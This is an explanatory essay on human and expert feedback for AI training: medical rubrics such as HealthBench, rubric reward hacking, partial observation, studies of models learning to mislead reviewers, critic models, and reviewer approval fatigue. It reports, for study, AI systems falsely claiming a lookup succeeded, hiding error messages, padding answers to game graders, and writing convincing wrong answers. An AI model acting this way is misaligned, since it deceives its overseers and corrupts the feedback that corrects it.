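Users may also miss a fault because its effects appear later. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin may cause a bleed days after the conversation, when the customer no longer connects it to the chatbot's advice. If a chatbot drafts an invalid will, the user may die before anyone finds out. In other cases, a profession or a court decides what counts as correct. A user may be pleased with a letter claiming a tax deduction, but the law determines whether she is entitled to it.

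Experts add much less when users can test an answer themselves, as programmers do by running code, or when the answer is a matter of taste. Expertise also does not always mean a professional qualification. The OpenAI testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o had long experience of talking to the company's models.

### Turning a pharmacist's knowledge into points

A pharmacist can't review every answer a busy website gives, but she can write a rubric for a typical question once, and a language model can then mark any number of answers against it. Her rubric for the knee question might have five criteria, including one that deducts points for a dangerous mistake. The table shows the marks for three replies: the one the customer received, a short one that only asks what else she takes, and a long one that recommends ibuprofen and then lists warnings.

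| Criterion | Points | Reply she received | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what else she takes before recommending a medicine | +10 | No | Yes | No |
| Warns that ibuprofen is risky with blood thinners | +5 | No | No | Yes |
| Says which symptoms need a doctor | +4 | No | No | Yes |
| Uses plain words | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen without knowing what else she takes | −10 | Yes | No | Yes |
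| **Total** | | −8 | 12 | 1 |

The score is the total divided by the 21 positive points available, and a negative total counts as zero. The short reply scores 57%, the long one 5% and the reply she received 0%. Without the last criterion, the long reply would score 52%, almost as high as the short one. That criterion is also the hardest to write, because the pharmacist has to foresee a mistake rather than list what belongs in a good answer.

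A developer can use such scores to test a finished model or to provide a reward signal in training. In both cases the pharmacist has set the standard in advance, and the marking model checks whether answers meet it.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that it released in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. They produced 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties, and wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets.

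OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marking with that of doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55 and 75% of the time. A marking model can hardly do better than that, because no single doctor's view is the agreed answer.

In 2026 OpenAI added a harder test, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 conversations in which clinicians ask the questions. In about a third, doctors were deliberately trying to make the model fail. To discourage padding, the scoring deducts about 1.5 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Vellum, a software company, reports a score of 63.4 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Reference, a website that tracks such results, notes that Anthropic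 scores its models differently, so Anthropic's own figures can't be ranked with OpenAI's.

Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists a score of only 43.7 for doctors' answers, even though the doctors had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Some of the gap between doctors and models may come from the test, because a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. The models may also have written more complete answers. OpenAI still relied on doctors to decide what a good answer had to contain, which is a different skill from writing one.

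### What doctors disagree about

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the HealthBench doctors on whether a reply met a given criterion. Each case usually had two doctors judging it, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The doctors said "met" 77% of the time, so if they had answered at random at that rate, two doctors would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

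Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion for another 15.8%. The rest, about 82%, depended on the particular case and how a particular doctor saw it. Seven doctors marked unusually, but discarding their votes reduced the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the borderline ones.

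When a conversation left out relevant facts or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds that doctors would disagree were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the odds didn't measurably change. Doctors disagreed most, on 30% of cases, about criteria for whether a reply had sought enough context. In the pharmacy, one pharmacist may likewise think a question about other medicines is essential, while another thinks it excessive for a sore knee. A company could reduce some of this disagreement by giving its experts more background, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

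### Doctors' ratings in working clinics

Experts' judgements can reliably show whether a system helps on average, even when the experts often disagree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an assistant called AI Consult in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at key points in a visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer had to acknowledge a red alert but made every decision.

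Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. For about a quarter of these records, two doctors gave separate ratings so the researchers could measure agreement with kappa.

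| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with the assistant | Visits needed to avoid one error | Agreement between doctors (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 32% | 11 | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 0.22 |

Agreement this low would make a single verdict a poor guide to a single visit, but it distorts a comparison between groups less. Suppose 20% of visits without the assistant and 10% of visits with it contain a real error. The raters catch three-quarters of real errors, but they also report errors in one-fifth of the visits that have none. They will report errors in 31% of visits without the assistant and 25.5% with it. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.5, but the reported error rate is still lower with the assistant. A developer who trained a model on the individual verdicts would have a bigger problem,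 because 16 of every 31 visits reported to contain errors without the assistant would actually have none.

The ratings may also be biased. The doctors saw only the records, and the assistant prompted clinicians to fill in missing details such as vital signs, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. GPT-4.1 also rated the records, and its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. It belongs to the same family of models as the assistant, so its ratings may favour the treatments the assistant suggests. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and co-wrote the paper with Penda's staff.

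The patients' own reports would not have revealed the difference. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the assistant said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients responded to the follow-up call. Many common illnesses also clear up whatever the treatment, so patients who recover have little reason to suspect they received the wrong medicine.

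The panel's ratings could measure the assistant's effect on treatment errors, but Penda needed people in the clinics to find out what was limiting it. In surveys and group discussions, clinicians helped Penda's staff see that some alerts recommended tests the clinics couldn't perform. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that slow software was delivering alerts too late. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. After Penda fixed these problems and coached clinicians to act on the alerts, the reduction reached the 13% shown in the table.

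### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each training question a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from a reference answer to each question, because rubrics by human experts are scarce and expensive.

In one experiment, researchers compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by doctors. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. In the versions that used rubrics, a grading model read the whole rubric and gave each reply a single score out of ten.

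| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of ten, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A mark out of ten, after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by doctors | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by doctors did about as well as rubrics that a model wrote from good answers, so a company may not need an expert to write every criterion. But some expert knowledge is still needed, since rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer scored lower. The weak result for imitation is consistent with the low scores of doctors' own answers on HealthBench Professional.

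These gains are less secure than they look, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in both training and testing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested what happens when GPT-4o-mini supplies the reward for training on medical questions. Three stronger judges checked the criteria that each new version of the model had just begun to meet, according to GPT-4o-mini. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. GPT-4o-mini's most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. When a stronger model did the grading, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

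Even the stronger marker didn't make the answers better overall. The three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. One likely reason is that about 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding or checking for errors. In HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, 22.5% of the points depended on avoiding or checking for errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the pitfalls their models had written made no difference to the score, and suggested that anticipating a model's mistakes takes human expertise. If so, an expert's time may be best spent on criteria like the pharmacist's last one.

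#### A feverish baby

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how training on medical rubrics changed a small model's scores on HealthBench. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a smaller set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, which concern whether the reply gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

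The researchers could see the cause before training. They edited the untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model that left out that advice and mentioned an extra test would therefore earn a higher reward.

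Length was only part of the problem. HealthBench Professional's deduction for length would take about 26 points off the reply about the baby, but when the researchers shortened the trained model's answers by 42%, the main decisions were no better. It helped more to group the criteria, so that a reply earns the points for a stage of the consultation, such as deciding where the patient should go next, only if it meets every criterion for that stage and doesn't commit a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score for the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the other score, but the untrained model scored 54.1. Other models did all the marking, so the researchers don't claim to have measured clinical usefulness.

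Grouping prevents a model from making up for a missed emergency with reminders to drink water, but it relies on the marker detecting when one part of a group is missing. Failing to detect this was GPT-4o-mini's most common error. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing a rubric's weaknesses before training, so that the model has fewer to exploit.

### Too few experts, and whose standard?

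Borgohain and Mariathas cite an estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations. If a doctor needs half an hour to write a rubric for each conversation, a set of that size would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one doctor's working time. A rater who judges 80 pairs an hour could produce 200,000 comparison labels in the same time. Experts can write rubrics for common and dangerous questions, but not for the unusual combinations of circumstances that people bring to a deployed system.

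Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, suggest a way to get more from each hour of expert time. Experts edit a general guideline in plain words, and a model uses it to write the criteria for each new pair of answers. When the system misjudges a case, an expert can find the faulty principle and rewrite it without retraining the marking model. The pharmacist could add "Ask about other medicines before recommending any painkiller" once and have it apply to back pain and headaches as well as knees. A mistake in the guideline would also affect all of these cases.

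Experts also bring the outlook of their own profession. Only 29 of the 108 doctors who rated the Penda visits were from Kenya. The researchers told the doctors what resources the clinics had, but the doctors were judging the work of clinical officers, who have less training and see many patients. The reported results imply that the doctors found errors in about 57% of treatment plans made without the assistant, which may reflect poor care, a demanding standard or both. No panel of clinical officers or patients rated the same records.

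Penda's staff had to settle one such question when, in early tests, the assistant raised red alerts whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. The staff thought the alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' practice too drastically, so they chose a more lenient threshold. Medical knowledge can show that a fuller history catches more illness, but it doesn't determine how much of that benefit a clinic should give up to see more patients.

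Judgements of this kind are common in rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the HealthBench criteria they studied. By majority vote, the models labelled about 70% of them normative, meaning that they concerned what a reply ought to do and not only whether it was factually right. The models agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact share is uncertain.

The pharmacist is well placed to estimate how often ibuprofen harms people on blood thinners and how often customers forget to mention a medicine. But her training doesn't make her a better judge of how much privacy and convenience other people should give up to reduce the risk. Her ten-point penalty means that every customer must list their medicines on a website before getting advice, including the many who take none and those who would rather not say. Pharmacists may also value caution more than customers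 do, and they have an interest in sending people to a pharmacist.

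## Can people give sound feedback on work they cannot check?

A pharmacist can misjudge an AI assistant's answer to a question within her expertise if she can't check its work. Suppose the assistant tries to look up a customer's prescriptions, fails, and still says, "I've looked at your prescriptions, and ibuprofen is fine for you." The pharmacist reviewing the conversation sees the answer but not the failed lookup. She knows that ibuprofen is risky for people taking warfarin, and she would reject the answer if she could see the lookup record.

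Suppose the pharmacy also asks an AI agent to rewrite the lookup software. The agent delivers 2,000 lines of code that contain a mistake, and an engineer has ten minutes to review them. He can see every line, but he lacks the time, and perhaps the skill, to find the mistake.

Researchers call the pharmacist's problem partial observation, and the company can solve it by showing her more. Showing the engineer more would make his problem worse, because he already has more than he can read.

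### Why training rewards work that looks right

Both obstacles lead reviewers to approve some bad work. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that reviewers approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). Training on approval could raise this to 75% by making the model right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). It could also reach 75% with the model still right only half the time, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for reviewers to approve 60% of them (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6). Both changes earn the same reward, so training tends towards whichever is easier. On a task near the limit of the model's ability, that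 may well be making wrong answers more convincing.

### Hiding an error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when reviewers see only part of what a system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the reviewer sees only a log. The assistant can leave out a difficult component, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that command. If it fails, the log shows an error only when the assistant hasn't suppressed it, so a suppressed failure looks the same as never trying to install the component.

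These numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, no attempt 0, a failure with an error message −4, and a silent failure −5 because the user doesn't know about it. Installation succeeds half the time. A reviewer who finds nothing in the log believes with probability p that an installation failed silently, so she scores the log −5p on average.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Score from a trusting reviewer (p = 0.1) | Score from a suspicious reviewer (p = 0.9) |
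|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the component out | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Installs it normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and suppresses errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

Training on the trusting reviewer's judgements teaches the assistant to suppress errors for any p below 0.8. More comparisons wouldn't help, because she draws the same wrong conclusion from every empty log.

Suspicious reviewers can also give misleading feedback. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a reviewer who mistakes this for laziness gives it a poor score. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

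Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two faults to expect. They assume that the same events always produce the same log and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. If the behaviour that looks best to reviewers differs from the behaviour that is best, training produces at least one of the following:

- **Deceptive inflation.** Reviewers overrate the system by more than they would if it behaved in the best way.
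- **Overjustification.** The system gives up something of value so that reviewers underrate it less.

Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. The examples are tiny and use simulated reviewers, so they show how the faults arise but not how common they are. Lang and colleagues cite web search in ChatGPT as a real case, since users rate its answers without seeing everything the model read.

In principle, a developer could correct for reviewers' beliefs. In four simulated cases, a learning algorithm that was given those beliefs found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck, while ordinary training found it in none. In practice, reviewers' beliefs are hard to know and can easily change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred.

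Showing reviewers some independent evidence is simpler. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of AI sessions and judged whether the system had followed instructions about how to work or only claimed to. Their agreement was little better than chance (kappa 0.13), and their majority vote identified none of the 15 responses that had complied. The study was small and the task deliberately difficult, but the pharmacist is in the same position. "I've looked at your prescriptions" reads the same whether or not the lookup worked, and the pharmacist could tell which from one line of the error log.

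### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reviewers who could see the work but couldn't check all of it. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read one in full. In the other task, a second small model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

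For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on earlier judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from a chatbot-comparison website. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest official tests, because reviewers in a pilot study tended to write a couple of simple tests themselves. Reviewers then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

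| | Reading, reward from earlier judgements | Reading, reward from website votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reviewers' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were correct barely more often than before. In the first column, reviewers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

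Reviewers' comments and the answers themselves suggest that training made the reading model's arguments consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of them.

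Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-examined the code and found that during training the program had cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. In about 87% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training on the website-vote reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information by design, because real reviewers can't read everything either, but their original paper doesn't mention this.

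The reviewers did approve more wrong answers, though nobody has repeated that part of the study. It is much less clear that ordinary training would have produced such persuasive answers. A model that can't see the passage can't become right more often, so it can earn more approval only by making its wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments. In the programming task, they found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this study shows it. Developers can reduce that incentive by giving both the model and whatever scores it enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

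### Can an AI system help the reviewer?

Reviewers who lack time or skill can get help from another model. Research on helping people judge work they couldn't judge well alone is called scalable oversight.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. Contractors who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it, so the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention, and the researchers used these ratings to provide the reward for training.

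CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors reviewing code on their own, even though the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints than the contractors did. When contractors started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

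The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit a little, because the critic selected which answers were reviewed again and some contractors may have believed a false criticism. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether a model trained on the improved labels writes better code, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

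A critic can help the engineer check his 2,000 lines, but one that reads only the conversation can't help the pharmacist, because it has no record of the failed lookup either.

#### Dividing the work between people and a model

Another approach is to let a model judge the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful human raters.

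An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right for 80.6%. The share of the 50 verdicts that agreed measured the AI rater's confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because the combined method used people's verdicts for only about one sentence in seven.

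Jain and colleagues then gave people various kinds of help from the AI rater with the hard sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages were the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the AI rater was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) without lowering it when the rater was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it, a difference within chance). People who also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when it was right (84 to 86%), but less accurate than people without help when it was wrong, which suggests that they tended to copy the verdict instead of judging the evidence.

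With help from the quotations, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the raters without help had done their work earlier. In a later round, more practised people reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% with no help. By then the quotations made no measurable difference, and showing people the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

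Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. The combinations of people and models it tried were on average little better than whichever was more accurate alone, even though the two made different mistakes and combining them should have helped. Help from a model sometimes made people more accurate overall but less likely to correct the model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. They took its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The problem also occurs outside safety work. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse,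 on average, than the better of the two alone.

An AI assistant can make reviewers more accurate overall and still leave a developer with worse training data. Suppose the assistant judges 80 of 100 answers correctly. Without help, reviewers judge 65 of those 80 correctly and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 77. After seeing the assistant's verdicts, they judge 76 of the 80 correctly but only six of the other 20, for a total of 82. Their feedback now contains 14 of the assistant's mistakes instead of eight, and these errors are systematic rather than random. If the model in training resembles the assistant, it is likely to make the same mistakes, and reviewers are now less likely to correct them.

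### Approving an agent's work for hours

An agent that works for hours presents both obstacles. It may edit hundreds of files and run commands whose effects the user never sees. Many agents ask for permission before risky steps, and a developer could learn from each approval or refusal.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the permission request gave users too little information. For example, a request may show the command that runs a script but not what the script will do. The reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report an agent they stopped in time.

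*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work wears out the reviewer. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, so people begin to approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work and become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

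Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence from several fields. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Chatbot users mistook fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Other studies found that people who rely on automation lose some of their skill and vigilance. But some of the evidence is developers' own accounts of boredom, and some comes from quite different tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

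Mitchell and colleagues' warning about training follows from the difference between a, the share of correct work that reviewers approve, and f, the share of wrong work they approve. If each approval earns an agent a reward of 1, and an alert reviewer approves 95% of its correct steps and 20% of its wrong ones, a correct step earns 0.75 more on average than a wrong one. If she is tired and approves 98% and 90%, the difference falls to 0.08. The agent then has little incentive to be right, and a plan that is easy to skim may earn as much as a correct one. An agent trained on her approvals could learn to write confident summaries that leave out the difficulties, and she would then read the next request even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but they report no experiment in which training on tired people's approvals made an agent worse.

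The company might not notice, because a high approval rate, like the rare overrides in the data centres, can mean either that the work is good or that nobody is checking it. A tired reviewer who started approving everything would make the agent look slightly better.

People may also approve actions less carefully because they are supervising in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) likewise found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its requests less closely. We can learn much more about the agent's work from these users' interruptions than from their approvals. But only 20% of the developers in that study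 logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble finding a mistake they missed at the time.

Even a refusal can be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that when a user denies an agent permission, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. This helps if the user only wanted to protect one file, but is unwelcome if she objected to the whole plan. The study also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so developers shouldn't read them as growing trust.

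#### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adjust to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to assess, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Jain and colleagues' results give the objection some support, since the accuracy of individual raters working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. But those raters judged one sentence at a time and did not have to keep up with an agent.

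Others expect better tools and clearer explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools can help, but argue that explanations can also increase misplaced trust and that no screen design can eliminate fatigue. The fact-checking results support both sides, because quotations helped inexperienced raters but the AI rater's reasoning misled them.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the last objection, that better-aligned systems won't need much supervision, relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The objection is also circular if developers plan to align those systems by training them on the approvals of the same tired people. Automatic checks can avoid this circularity for work that a program can test, such as code, but not for most advice.

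Their remedies include asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend breaks and rotating staff between tasks. A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

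The pharmacy could plant a wrong answer in its review queue that recommends ibuprofen to a customer on warfarin. If the pharmacist approves it, she needs a break, and the company should leave her recent approvals out of the training data. This tests only whether she catches mistakes that someone already knew how to plant.

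## Can public deliberation decide what a system should do?

A pharmacist can tell whether a chatbot's answer breaks the pharmacy's rule about asking customers what other medicines they take, but she can't tell from the answer whether the pharmacy should have that rule. Some customers would list their medicines on a website to avoid a bleed, while others would rather take a small risk than tell a chatbot about their prescriptions. Both groups may understand the facts, so collecting more ratings won't make them agree, and somebody has to decide which rule applies.

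The company could show 1,000 customers the quick answer and the cautious one and adopt whichever most of them preferred. Or it could bring twenty customers together with a pharmacist and ask them to agree on a rule. Suppose one customer says that listing her medicines feels intrusive, another describes her father's bleed, and the pharmacist explains that only certain medicines are dangerous with ibuprofen. Somebody then suggests that the assistant name those medicines and ask for a single yes or no. Discussion can add a better option that a vote between the two original answers would have left out, and it can also change what people want.

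Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trace the first approach to social choice theory, which studies formulas for combining people's preferences. They also see this theory behind the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF. The second approach draws on deliberative theory, which arose in reaction to such formulas and stresses weighing arguments.

### A constitution written by the public

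In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate.

The exercise used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, or constitution. A grading model reads two answers to the same request and decides which one fits a principle better. Its choices take the place of some raters' comparison labels. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution for Claude themselves, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the public version, the work went in six steps:

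1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part.
2. On a website running Polis, a platform for surveying large groups, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how the chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.
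3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it judged hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
4. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support and merged those that overlapped.
5. They turned each statement into an instruction for the grading model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
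6. They trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's and the other used Anthropic's.

Step 4 could have been a simple majority vote, but the researchers wanted to protect minorities. Polis had sorted participants by their votes into two groups, with roughly 65% of people in group A and 35% in group B. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

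score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement that one group dislikes therefore scores badly even if most people support it, as these two invented statements show.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they worked down the list of public statements until they had 95 ideas from it too. They did not base the cut-off on a theory of fairness.

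*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than that, since it rejects a statement with 76% support. But it protects only groups that the software finds in the votes. If a tenth of each group uses a screen reader and opposes a rule that everyone else likes, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes comfortably.

#### What the public chose

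About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced and objective information, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the chatbot should do, while Anthropic wrote more about what it should avoid.

Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists some of the statements that were left out of the constitution. "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister" had little support from anyone. Two others were left out because the groups disagreed about them. One of these statements put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out was consistent with the method, but it means the constitution has no rule where people disagreed and most needed a decision.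 The model's behaviour on such questions depends on its earlier training.

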